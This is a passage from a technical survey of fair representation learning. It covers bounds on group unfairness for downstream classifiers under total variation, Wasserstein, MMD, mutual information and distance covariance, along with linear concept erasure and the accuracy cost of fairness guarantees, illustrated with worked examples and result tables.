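This theorem rules out only exact fairness combined with exact prediction, which is a narrower result than the abstract suggests when it calls the search for representations that guarantee fairness across tasks "basically a futile effort". The theorem does not show how large the gaps must be if the heads are, say, 90 percent accurate, and Lechner and colleagues name such quantitative trade-offs as a direction for further research. It also does not show that accurate firms will be unfair, because a firm that predicts admissions or arthritis perfectly has no equalized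 odds gap for that label. The violation appears when someone uses a head for one label to make decisions about the other, as an adversarial or careless consumer might.

The theorem also does not affect the demographic parity bound. Lechner and colleagues accept that a producer who knows the population can guarantee demographic parity, although they prove separate results about changing populations and added features. A producer who does not know what consumers will predict can therefore promise demographic parity on a stated population, but can promise equalized odds only for a specified label.

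### When a prediction should mean the same in both groups

Some disputes concern a third kind of criterion, which requires that people with the same score have the same rate of outcomes in each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) describes the best-known case, the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, as equalized odds does, while Northpointe was applying the third criterion.

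For yes-or-no predictions, the criterion behind Northpointe's reply is *predictive rate parity*, which requires that among people who receive the same prediction, the share with a positive label is the same in both groups. Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation can guarantee this for every head unless the base rates are equal. Every representation allows a head that accepts everybody, and the share of accepted people with a positive label is then each group's base rate. In the nursing example, that is 20 percent for younger patients and 50 percent for older ones.

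Equal base rates are necessary but not sufficient. In the coin example, both age groups have a base rate of 50 percent, yet among the people the head accepts, everyone under 70 goes into hospital and nobody aged 70 or over does.

### When the label is predictable from the representation

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, offer a partial way around these limits. They show that a producer can guarantee several criteria approximately, without knowing the label during training, for tasks whose label turns out to be predictable from Z. Two numbers describe the representation:

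- α is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two protected groups, TV.
- β is an upper limit on 1 minus the total variation distance between people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. A small β means that some head can predict Y with a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − β/2.

Shen and colleagues consider seven measures of unfairness: the demographic parity gap, the differences in true and false positive rates, the average of those two differences, and three measures of calibration. For every head, each measure satisfies

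unfairness ≤ C × max(α, β)

The constant C depends on the measure, the base rates and the relative sizes of the groups. The bound applies to the population on which α and β hold, and it requires β for the label the consumer predicts. The producer can train without that label, but someone needs labelled data to find out whether the guarantee is useful for the task.

The case α = β = 0 shows why predictability helps. If β is zero, Z determines Y. If α is also zero, Z is independent of S, and therefore so is the pair (Z, Y). Error rates and predictive rates depend only on this pair, so they are the same in both groups. But Y is then also independent of S, so α and β can both be zero only if the base rates are equal.

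The constant C can be large. In the coin example with 95 percent of patients under 70, TV is zero, and the head g(Z) = Z predicts Y with a balanced accuracy of 0.95, so β is 0.10. The true positive rates still differ by 1, so C must be at least 10. This weakens Shen and colleagues' suggestion that the tasks outside their guarantee matter less because inaccurate predictions are unlikely to be deployed. A firm could well deploy this head because it is right 95 percent of the time, although it is wrong about every older patient.

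Instead of relying on C, Shen and colleagues calculate the tightest possible bounds by linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. They tested the bounds on census data, with sex as the protected attribute, and on images of an object mounted on a mechanical arm, with the object's colour as the protected attribute. In the images, the other attributes were independent of colour. These are the results for the difference in true positive rates:

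| Label | Balanced accuracy, protected attribute | Balanced accuracy, label | Guaranteed limit | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 0.573 | 0.681 | 1.0 | 0.038 |
| Object shape (images) | 0.507 | 0.846 | 0.336 | 0.007 |
| Background colour (images) | 0.507 | 0.961 | 0.106 | 0.004 |

A limit of 1.0 guarantees nothing, since two rates can never differ by more than that. The limits become useful only for the images, where the protected attribute is unrelated to the labels. Records about people rarely have this property. The limits are also calculated using an estimate of α from a trained adversary, not the optimal one, so they are not strict certificates.

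### Asking for two criteria at once

A producer might still want both demographic parity and equalized odds for a known label. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, features that satisfy both exactly carry no information about Y. The proof takes one line. If Z is aligned within each label, the difference between the groups' distributions of Z is

(p₀ − p₁) × [P(Z | Y = 1) − P(Z | Y = 0)]

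Demographic parity for every head requires this to be zero. Since p₀ and p₁ differ, the bracketed term must be zero for every head, so Z has the same distribution for every label.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove an approximate version. For a yes-or-no head, let ε be the demographic parity gap and ρ the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. Then in each group

|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₀ − p₁|

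With base rates of 20 and 50 percent, ε + ρ must be at least 0.21 for a head with true and false positive rates of 80 and 10 percent. The nursing head that satisfies equalized odds meets this limit exactly, with ε = 0.21 and ρ = 0. A producer can lower the demographic parity gap by starting from a conditionally aligned representation and replacing Z with a fixed value for a random share of patients. If the producer does this for half of the patients and the firm rejects all of those, the head's true and false positive rates fall to 40 and 5 percent. Its demographic parity gap falls to 0.105, and its equalized odds gap stays at zero.

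The theorem that gives the paper its title concerns checklists whose items each compare the average of some function of the data between the two groups. If the groups' distributions differ, data that satisfy every item on a finite checklist still fail some other comparison of this kind. So a head that passes a list of fairness tests does not show that Z is safe for other heads. This is consistent with the TV bound, which covers every event at once. A finite list is enough when Z takes finitely many values. With four cells, for example, if the two groups have equal probabilities in three of them, they must also have equal probabilities in the fourth. The theorem does not show that the difference a checklist misses matters for any real decision. That depends on the application, as Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge.

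Mathematics alone cannot settle which criterion to use. Matsui Smola and Smola think the choice depends on the setting. For example, a court might care most about error rates and an employer about selection rates. Lechner and colleagues favour criteria that count perfectly accurate decisions as fair, arguing that a court that convicts all criminals and nobody else should not be accused of unfairness. Equalized odds meets this condition, but it treats the recorded label as correct. If doctors have admitted younger patients more readily than equally sick older ones, the label reflects that habit, and a head can reproduce it and still have an equalized odds gap of zero. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not depend on the label, but it lowers accuracy when base rates differ.

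### More than two groups

Protected attributes often have more than two values. The bound then applies to each pair of groups, so no head's acceptance rates for two groups can differ by more than the total variation distance between those groups' representation distributions. A producer with five age bands has ten pairs to check and can guarantee only that no gap in acceptance rates exceeds the largest of the ten distances. A shortcut is to compare each group's distribution with one reference, such as the whole population's. If every group is within ε of the reference, any two groups are within 2ε of each other. For equalized odds, the producer has to check the pairs within each value of the label.

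Several attributes at once are harder, because checking them one at a time can miss a large difference. Suppose an encoder assigns Z as follows, and the four combinations of sex and race are equally common:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
| Men | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |

Z = 1 for half of the women, half of the men, half of the white people and half of the Black people, so Z is independent of sex and also independent of race. A producer who checked each attribute separately would find a distance of zero both times. But the head g(Z) = Z accepts every white woman and no Black woman, a gap of 1. In discussing features, Lechner and colleagues also note that variables can be independent in pairs without all being independent together.

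The solution is to treat each combination as its own group. The example then has four groups and six pairs of groups, and four of those pairs have a distance of 1. A limit that holds for every pair of combinations also holds for each attribute alone because, for instance, the distribution of Z among women is a weighted average of its distributions among white women and Black women. As the table shows, a limit that holds for each attribute alone may not hold for every pair of combinations.

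The number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups and 780 pairs, and equalized odds for a yes-or-no label doubles the number of comparisons. Some groups will contain few people, so the producer will have little data to estimate their distances from other groups. The producer must also decide in advance which attributes to combine, since a guarantee for sex and race does not protect a subgroup defined by disability.

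## Choosing a distance that covers the heads

TV also covers heads that predict a number instead of a yes or no, such as one that predicts the cost of each patient's care in dollars so a firm can set budgets. As in the exact case, each range of predictions corresponds to a set of representations, so the TV between the two groups' distributions of predictions is at most the TV between their distributions of representations.

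With a total variation (TV) distance of 0.10, the share of patients with a predicted cost above $20,000 differs by at most 10 percentage points between younger and older patients. The same bound holds for any other threshold. If the predictions vary continuously, the median prediction for older patients lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predictions for younger patients.

### Averages need a bounded range

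If every prediction lies between a and b, the groups' mean predictions satisfy

|E₀[g(Z)] − E₁[g(Z)]| ≤ (b − a) × TV

The proof rescales the predictions to (g − a) / (b − a), which lies between 0 and 1. The bound for lotteries limits the difference in the rescaled means to TV, and undoing the rescaling multiplies that limit by b − a. If predicted costs run from $0 to $200,000 and TV is 0.10, the means can differ by up to $20,000. A head on the four-cell representation reaches this limit by predicting $200,000 in cell 1 and $0 in the others.

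If a head's predictions have no fixed range, the gap between the groups' mean predictions can be arbitrarily large. For example, a head that predicts M dollars in cell 4 and zero elsewhere has a mean prediction of 0.10 × M for younger patients and 0.20 × M for older ones, so the gap is $1 million when M is $10 million. Reducing TV doesn't limit the gap unless TV is exactly zero. If TV is ε, the two groups' probabilities differ by ε on some set of representations, and for any G, a head that predicts G/ε on that set and zero elsewhere has a gap of G. A producer who wants to guarantee a limit on the gap in averages therefore has to make consumers cap their predictions.

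### A distance for each class of functions

TV is one member of a family of distances called *integral probability metrics*. To define one, choose a class V of functions of Z and take the largest difference in means that any of them produces:

D(V) = sup over v in V of |E₀[v(Z)] − E₁[v(Z)]|

If V contains every function with values between 0 and 1, D(V) is the total variation distance (TV). *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) lets the values range from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance.

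Every head in V has a mean gap of at most D(V), and no smaller limit holds for all of V. Adding a constant to a head doesn't change its gap, and multiplying the head by c multiplies the limit by |c|, so D(V) also covers shifted and rescaled versions of the heads in V.

The reason to consider a class smaller than the one for TV is that TV is hard to estimate from a sample. If Z varies continuously, no two patients in a sample have exactly the same representation. A head that accepts only the sampled points of group 0 then has a gap of 1 in the sample, so the TV between the two samples is always 1, even if the true TV is zero. A class of smoother functions cannot single out individual points in this way, so its distance is easier to estimate.

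The drawback is that some heads fall outside the class. Kong and colleagues prove a partial extension to these heads. If a head differs from some function in V by at most κ at every z, its gap is at most D(V) + 2κ. This bound is useful for smooth heads but not for yes-or-no decisions. A threshold head jumps from 0 to 1, and any continuous function differs from it by at least ½ on one side of the jump. So κ is at least ½ and the bound is at least 1, but the gap of a yes-or-no head never exceeds 1 anyway.

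### Wasserstein distance

A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if moving z by a distance d changes its value by at most L × d. The *Wasserstein distance* W is the integral probability metric for functions with L = 1. It also equals the smallest average distance that one group's points would have to move to match the other group's distribution. A head with Lipschitz constant L has a mean gap of at most L × W between the groups.

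The Wasserstein distance (W) covers some regressors that total variation (TV) does not. A linear cost model's predictions are unbounded, but its slope is fixed, so W limits the gap between groups in its mean prediction.

However, W does not cover heads that apply a threshold. Suppose everyone in group 0 has z = 0 and everyone in group 1 has z = 0.01. W is 0.01, but TV is 1 because z determines the group. A head that accepts everyone with z above 0.005 accepts all of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

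A smooth head can do almost the same. A logistic model with a slope of 1,000 inside the logistic function, centred at 0.005, gives probabilities of 0.007 and 0.993. Its Lipschitz constant is 250, so the Wasserstein limit is 2.5, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A firm could fit such a model through ordinary training if a steep slope improves its predictions.

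W also depends on the units of Z. If the producer divides every coordinate by 100, W falls by a factor of 100, but any consumer can undo this by multiplying them by 100. The rescaling doesn't change TV. A guarantee based on W therefore means little unless the producer also fixes the scale of Z and limits the slope of the heads.

Alternatively, the producer can have the encoder add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Two nearby points then become two bell curves that overlap almost completely. TV after the noise is at most about 0.4 × W/σ, where W is the distance before the noise. With W = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.04, and it applies to every head, including thresholds. The noise also blurs any useful differences between patients that are smaller than about 0.1.

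### Maximum mean discrepancy

A *kernel* k(x, y) measures how similar two points are. The usual example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards zero over a distance set by the width σ. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares average similarity within the groups to average similarity between them. Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, give the formula

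MMD² = E[k(Z₀, Z₀′)] + E[k(Z₁, Z₁′)] − 2 × E[k(Z₀, Z₁)]

where Z₀ and Z₀′ are independent draws from group 0, and Z₁ and Z₁′ from group 1.

MMD is also an integral probability metric. It uses weighted sums of kernel functions, v(z) = Σ aᵢ k(z, zᵢ), and the limits of such sums. Each function v has a *norm*, whose square is Σ aᵢaⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) for a finite sum, and MMD is the largest mean gap among functions with a norm of at most 1. A head with norm M in this kernel space therefore has a mean gap of at most M × MMD.

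MMD is easy to estimate because it needs only averages over pairs of people. The Wasserstein distance requires a numerical search for the worst function, so Kong and colleagues chose MMD.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so an MMD of exactly zero covers every head, but a small positive value does not. For the groups at 0 and 0.01, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives an MMD of 0.01, although a threshold separates the groups completely. The Gaussian kernel space contains only continuous functions, so it contains no thresholds. Its functions can approximate a threshold, but the closer they come, the larger their norms and the weaker the limit that MMD places on them.

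The MMD depends heavily on the kernel's width. With a width of 0.001, the same two groups have an MMD of 1.41, close to the largest value a Gaussian kernel can give. Deka and Sutherland warn that an encoder trained against a single kernel can learn to "hide" group information at a very different scale. They use a grid of Gaussian kernels with different widths, which makes hiding harder but still checks only those widths.

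### Equal means and linear erasure

With the simplest kernel, the dot product x · y, MMD is the distance between the groups' mean representations. If the means are equal, every linear score a + b · z has the same average in both groups, but the share of each group that scores above a threshold can still differ.

Suppose z is −1 or +1 with equal chance in group 0 and always 0 in group 1. Both groups have mean zero. A head that accepts z above 0.5 accepts half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. A head that accepts everyone except those at zero has a gap of 1. A firm interested only in accuracy could easily choose the first head, which makes no mistakes if the people at +1 are exactly those with a positive label.

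This example matters for *linear concept erasure*, which edits existing representations to remove information about an attribute. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that makes the group means equal while changing the representations as little as possible in mean squared distance. The method rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the attribute, and then undoes the rescaling. With two groups, it removes only one direction.

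Belrose and colleagues prove that equal means are equivalent to *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear predictor of S achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. This includes the logistic loss, the usual choice for fitting classifiers, so a logistic regression trained to predict S from a representation with equal means does no better than the best constant prediction.

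The LEACE abstract says the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept", which is easy to misread because a linear threshold rule may still detect it. In the example above, the means are already equal, so LEACE would leave the representation unchanged. Yet guessing "group 0" for z above 0.5 and "group 1" otherwise has a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Fitting with a convex loss would not produce this rule, but a consumer can still use it. The paper also proves that every linear predictor on erased data has "statistical parity", defined there as equal average scores, not equal acceptance rates after a threshold.

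Belrose and colleagues tested erasure on short biographies, using representations from the language model BERT to predict each person's profession, with gender as the protected attribute. Erasure reduced the typical difference in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. They then refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, as every consumer does with its own head. Accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the difference rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This is consistent with their theorem, which covers average scores across everyone, not true positive rates within each profession.

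Equalising the means within each label as well would solve this only by removing what a linear model could learn about Y when base rates differ. The two requirements then conflict, as demographic parity and equalized odds do, because if the groups' means are equal both overall and within each label, the mean of Z is the same for both labels. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this conflict for linear guardedness in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They also applied LEACE to representations from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from a collection of celebrity photographs. With all four models, the protected attribute remained detectable among images with the same label. They add that the guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser, but not automatically on new data.

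Matching the variances too doesn't guarantee equal acceptance rates. Suppose z is still −1 or +1 in group 0, while in group 1 it is 0 half of the time and −√2 or +√2 a quarter of the time each. Both groups now have mean 0 and variance 1, but no value of z occurs in both, so TV is still 1. The threshold at 0.5 accepts 50 percent of group 0 and 25 percent of group 1.

Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, propose two methods. The first matches means and variances for consumers who use logistic regression, and they acknowledge that it may leave S encoded in the representation. The second tries to match the full distributions. On census data, logistic regression guessed gender from the two methods' representations with 52 and 55 percent accuracy, while deep networks reached about 57 percent on both. Deep networks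 did modestly better in this experiment, but the theorem for matched means does not limit how accurately a deep network could guess S.

### Mutual information

*Mutual information*, I(Z; S), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S, here in nats (natural-log units). A small value limits the unfairness of every head because it bounds TV, even though mutual information is not an integral probability metric.

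The derivation uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(P ‖ Q), which is the average of ln(P(z)/Q(z)) when z comes from P. Write π₀ and π₁ for the two groups' shares of the population, P₀ and P₁ for their distributions of Z, and P = π₀P₀ + π₁P₁ for the distribution in the whole population. Then

I(Z; S) = π₀ × KL(P₀ ‖ P) + π₁ × KL(P₁ ‖ P)

1. Pinsker's inequality states that KL(P ‖ Q) is at least twice the square of the total variation distance between P and Q.
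2. Since P₀ − P = π₁(P₀ − P₁), the distance between group 0 and the whole population is π₁ × TV. In the same way, the distance between group 1 and the whole population is π₀ × TV.
3. Substituting these distances gives I(Z; S) ≥ 2π₀π₁²TV² + 2π₁π₀²TV². The shares add up to 1, so the right-hand side equals 2π₀π₁TV².

Rearranging gives

TV ≤ √( I(Z; S) / (2π₀π₁) )

With groups of equal size, a mutual information of 0.005 nats guarantees a TV of at most 0.10. If one group makes up only 5 percent of the population, the same mutual information only guarantees a TV of at most 0.23. I(Z; S) is an average over the population, so a small group's representations can differ a lot without raising it much.

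The limit is not tight. With groups of equal size, the four-cell representation has a mutual information of about 0.012 nats, which gives a limit of 0.16, but its TV is only 0.10.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved that mutual information bounds the demographic parity gap of any decision rule based on Z. Earlier papers had justified the same objective by noting that processing Z cannot add information about S, but Gupta and colleagues point out that this fact alone does not bound the gap. Their proof uses a sharper inequality than Pinsker's, but it bounds the gap by the full sum of absolute differences between the two distributions rather than half of it, so for small gaps their bound is about twice as large as the one above.

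A single mutual information value can bound the distance between every pair of groups. By the same argument, the distance between groups i and j is at most √( I(Z; S) × (πᵢ + πⱼ) / (2πᵢπⱼ) ). With five age bands of equal size and a mutual information of 0.005, no two bands are more than 0.16 apart.

A guarantee needs an upper bound on I(Z; S), but Gupta and colleagues describe estimating and bounding mutual information from data as an active research problem. They write I(Z; S) as I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S), which is valid when the encoder uses only X and independent noise. They bound the first term from above and the second from below. The resulting upper bound holds for the population but can be loose, and the producer still has to estimate it from a sample.

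### Distance covariance and replacement heads

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, a paper they revised in 2026, use a measure that needs neither an adversary nor a kernel width. The squared *distance covariance* between S and Z is

DC(S, Z) = E[‖S − S′‖ ‖Z − Z′‖] − 2 × E[‖S − S′‖ ‖Z − Z″‖] + E‖S − S′‖ × E‖Z − Z′‖

where the primes mark independent draws of people from the population. It is large when people who differ in S also tend to be far apart in Z, and it is zero only if S and Z are independent. During training, Shi and colleagues minimise the prediction loss plus λ × DC(S, Z), minus a reward for dependence between Z and the label. For equalized odds, they compute the penalty within each label.

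They also prove a bound for heads that someone else trains later. Suppose there are two groups, Z has a bounded length, and the head has a norm of at most M in the space of the kernel ½(‖u‖ + ‖v‖ − ‖u − v‖). Then

|E₀[g(Z)] − E₁[g(Z)]| ≤ M / (2π₀π₁) × √DC(S, Z)

For two groups, √DC(S, Z) equals 2π₀π₁ times the MMD for this kernel, so the bound is the MMD limit in another form. It applies to the mean scores of heads with limited norm. For yes-or-no decisions, Shi and colleagues take the function with norm at most M that best approximates the decision rule, and add to the bound twice its average error in the group where that error is larger.

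When Z is a single number, the square of the norm is the integral of the head's squared slope, so a head that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an interval of width w has a norm of 1/√w. If the groups are again at 0 and 0.01 and have equal sizes, DC is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.1 × M. A head that rises steadily from 0 to 1 between the two groups has M = 10, so the bound is 1, which equals its gap. The bound is correct, but it guarantees nothing for this head. A producer who wants to rely on the bound has to limit M, but a consumer training a neural network does not normally compute this norm.

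Another weakness of the equalized odds version is that it weights each label by the fourth power of its share of the population. If 10 percent of people have a positive label, that label gets about 0.00015 times the weight of the negative label, so differences in true positive rates barely affect the penalty. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting gives a weak guarantee for rare labels.

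To test whether fairness persists when the head changes, they trained an encoder and head together with the equalized odds penalty, then froze the encoder and discarded the head. They then trained a new classifier with one hidden layer to predict the same label, with no fairness penalty. The five tasks, with protected attributes in parentheses, were to predict income (gender), subscriptions to a bank deposit (age), occupations from biographies (gender), the sentiment of tweets (dialect), and wavy hair in photographs (gender).

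The table gives averages over 20 runs, in percentage points. The error-rate gap is the root mean square, across the possible labels, of the difference between the groups' true positive rates. For a yes-or-no label, this also captures differences in false positive rates. The score gap is the largest difference between the groups in the share of people whose predicted probability is above any one threshold. For occupations, the score gap is combined across labels.

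| Task | Error-rate gap: ordinary model | Original head | New head | Score gap: ordinary model | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.55 | 3.43 | 3.47 | 12.46 | 7.31 | 7.52 |
| Bank deposit | 2.42 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 11.31 | 8.23 | 8.66 |
| Occupation | 15.59 | 9.01 | 9.52 | 6.67 | 6.24 | 6.83 |
| Tweet sentiment | 38.95 | 10.47 | 10.93 | 39.86 | 8.41 | 9.12 |
| Wavy hair | 29.14 | 3.49 | 5.49 | 48.13 | 18.04 | 19.54 |

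Most of the large reductions in the gaps remained with the new head, and accuracy changed by at most 0.65 points. Small reductions could disappear, though. The new head's error-rate gap on bank deposits and its score gap on occupations were both larger than the ordinary model's.

Shi and colleagues note that the experiment does not test the bound, because the new heads do not come from the class in the theorem. The new heads also predict the same label as the original heads and are trained only for accuracy, so they provide little evidence about other tasks or adversarial consumers. The score gaps still give a lower limit on TV, because a threshold on a score is a yes-or-no head. For wavy hair, TV was at least about 0.20 on average.

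### Continuous protected attributes

So far, age has meant two groups or a few bands. A producer may prefer to treat it as a number, because the choice of bands is arbitrary and patients aged 69 and 70 hardly differ. But a sample contains at most one person of any exact age, so the producer can't compare samples from different ages in the usual way.

Kong and colleagues compare the distribution of Z at each value of S with its distribution in the whole population. They take an integral probability metric between the two and average it over S:

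EIPM = E over S of [ D(V) between Z given S and Z overall ]

This distance is the *expectation of integral probability metrics* (EIPM). The matching measure of a head's unfairness is the absolute difference between its mean prediction at each value of S and its mean prediction overall, averaged over S. For every head in V, this measure is at most the EIPM. The proof applies the ordinary bound at each value of S and averages the results. As with the ordinary bound, the bound rises by 2κ for heads within κ of V, and the Wasserstein version is multiplied by L for heads with Lipschitz constant L.

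To estimate the EIPM, Kong and colleagues start with one patient and weight the others by how close they are in age. The weighted sample approximates the distribution of Z at that patient's age, and they compute its distance from the unweighted sample. They repeat this for every patient and average the distances. A sample of n patients requires n distances, and finding each by numerical search would be too slow, so they use MMD, which has a closed formula.

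They prove that for a fixed encoder, the estimation error does not grow with the number of coordinates in Z. If the weights fall at the best rate and the class V is simple, the error shrinks roughly as n to the power −2/5, so halving it takes nearly six times as much data. Because the result includes an unspecified constant, a producer cannot turn it directly into a certificate.

Averaging over S can hide a large disparity that affects a small group. Suppose 2 percent of patients are over 90, and a head accepts none of them but half of the patients at every other age. Its overall acceptance rate is 49 percent. The average difference from that rate is 0.02 × 0.49 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.02, although the gap between the two groups is 0.50. A producer who cares about patients over 90 has to check them separately.

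Mutual information also works for a continuous attribute. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the distribution of Z given S and the overall distribution of Z, averaged over S, is at most √(I(Z; S)/2), which is 0.05 when the mutual information is 0.005. This bound covers heads that apply a threshold, which the MMD version of the EIPM does not, but like the EIPM it only limits an average over S.

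The choice of distance therefore depends on what consumers will do with Z and on what the producer can estimate:

| Distance | Heads covered | Type of S | Ease of estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | All yes-or-no heads; means of regressors with a bounded range | Groups, compared in pairs | Easy with a few cells, hard when Z is continuous |
| Wasserstein | Mean predictions of heads with a limited slope, even if unbounded | Groups, compared in pairs | Needs a numerical search; depends on the units of Z |
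| Maximum mean discrepancy | Mean predictions of heads with a limited norm in the kernel space | Groups, compared in pairs | Easy, but sensitive to the kernel's width |
| Equality of means | Mean linear scores, before any threshold | Groups | Very easy |
| Mutual information | All heads that TV covers | Groups; continuous S on average | Hard, because a guarantee needs an upper limit |
| Distance covariance | Mean predictions of heads with a limited norm in the distance-kernel space | Any type as a penalty; two groups for the bound above | Easy, with no kernel width to choose |
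| Expected integral probability metric, using MMD | The same heads as MMD, on average over S | Continuous | Closed formula, but needs a choice of weights across S |

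## The accuracy that the guarantee costs

A small demographic parity gap rules out accurate predictions for some tasks, whichever distance the producer chooses. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved how much error such a gap forces.

For group s, let pₛ be the base rate, rₛ the share of the group that a head accepts, and eₛ the head's error rate. The head makes two kinds of mistake. It misses a share m of the group that has a positive label, and wrongly accepts a share a that has a negative one. Then pₛ − rₛ = m − a, while eₛ = m + a, so

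|pₛ − rₛ| ≤ eₛ

By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from p₀ to p₁ is no longer than the route through r₀ and r₁:

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − p₁| ≤ e₀ + (demographic parity gap) + e₁

Rearranging, and using the fact that the gap is at most TV, gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − gap ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − TV

Suppose the base rates are 0.30 in group 0 and 0.10 in group 1. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least 0.20 under exact parity, and to at least 0.15 with a TV of 0.05. Some heads reach these limits. For example, a head can accept everybody with a positive label, plus enough people with negative labels in group 1 to raise that group's acceptance rate to 0.30. It makes no mistakes in group 0 and has an error rate of 0.20 in group 1. A head that accepts 20 percent of each group can instead have an error rate of 0.10 in both, and no head with exact parity can have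 both rates below 0.10.

Overall accuracy can hide this error when one group is small. If group 1 is only 5 percent of the population, the head that misclassifies a fifth of group 1 is still right for 99 percent of people.

In a longer version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) construct the most accurate randomised classifier that satisfies exact parity, assuming the best unconstrained classifiers are known. With more than two groups, the minimum error has no simple formula, but a linear program can compute it.

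### Forced error and extra error

The bound limits total error, which is not the same as the accuracy lost by making the representation fair. If a label is hard to predict, an ordinary model may already make more errors than the bound requires. Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the census income data, where men's and women's base rates differ by 0.197, is an example. They trained a network with an adversary and varied the weight of the adversary's penalty:

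| Penalty weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Minimum sum at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight from zero to 5 cut the gap by more than four fifths and added less than one percentage point to the overall error. Raising it further to 50 added 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap. These gaps were measured only for the head trained with each encoder, so they do not show how much accuracy would be lost by guaranteeing fairness for all heads.

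Zhao and Gordon also prove a result in favour of fair representations. The difference between the groups' error rates is at most TV plus a term for the noise in the labels and a term for the disagreement between the two groups' best prediction rules. If the labels are noiseless and the same rule is best for both groups, a small TV makes the error rates similar. But both conditions cannot hold when the base rates differ by more than TV, because the shared rule would then give the groups acceptance rates that differ by more than TV, which is impossible. In the census experiment, the difference in error rates barely changed, from 0.115 without a penalty to 0.112 with the largest penalty.

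### A ceiling on tasks nobody has named yet

TV is a property of the representation, so the bound applies to every label a consumer might choose. **If TV is at most ε, no head can be fully accurate on a task whose base rates differ by more than ε.** The two groups' error rates add up to at least the amount by which the base-rate difference exceeds ε, so at least one group has an error rate of half that amount or more. When a producer sets ε in advance, as Luo and colleagues propose, that choice also limits accuracy on tasks the producer doesn't know about.

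The nursing firm's base rates are 20 and 50 percent, a gap of 0.30. With ε = 0.05, the error rates of its two age groups sum to at least 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so at least one group has an error rate of 12.5 percent or more. If the producer wants to allow a head with an error rate of at most 5 percent in each group, ε has to be at least 0.30 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.20.

When nobody can predict the labels perfectly, it is more useful to replace Y with an existing model's decisions. The same triangle inequality then gives a lower bound on how many decisions have to change. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary models on the Heritage Health records. Their model for one category of claims, METAB3, had a demographic parity gap of 0.394 between age groups. If a firm replaced it with a head on a representation with a TV of 0.05,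 the shares of patients in the two groups whose decisions changed would add up to at least 0.394 − 0.05 = 0.344. Some of those changes might correct mistakes, so this total does not measure lost accuracy.

Making every head fair can reduce accuracy more than making one head fair. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that making whole records independent of S penalises any single task too heavily. They measure dependence by the highest correlation that any function of the data has with any function of S. Turning the data into a prediction can't raise this number, so a limit on the data is at least as strict as the same limit on the prediction. Their proposition doesn't quantify the difference.

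For a single known task, the producer can avoid the extra loss of accuracy by releasing only a fair head's yes-or-no decision, which makes TV equal to that head's gap. Pouget and colleagues point out that such a representation allows only four heads and would score as well as a richer one in any test that uses only that task. It is useless for most other purposes. The extra loss appears when Z has to serve several tasks, because two predictions released together can reveal more about S than either does alone.

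A producer who knows the label can also choose equalized odds, which does not rule out a perfect predictor.

### Equal base rates do not protect a task

When the base rates are equal, the right-hand side of the bound is zero or less, so parity doesn't require any error. If 30 percent of each group has a positive label, a producer could release the label itself as the representation. The TV would then be zero, and a head could predict the label perfectly. But an encoder trained for something else may not keep the information that predicts this label. If it keeps none, a consumer can do no better than reject everybody, which gives an error rate of 0.30 in each group.

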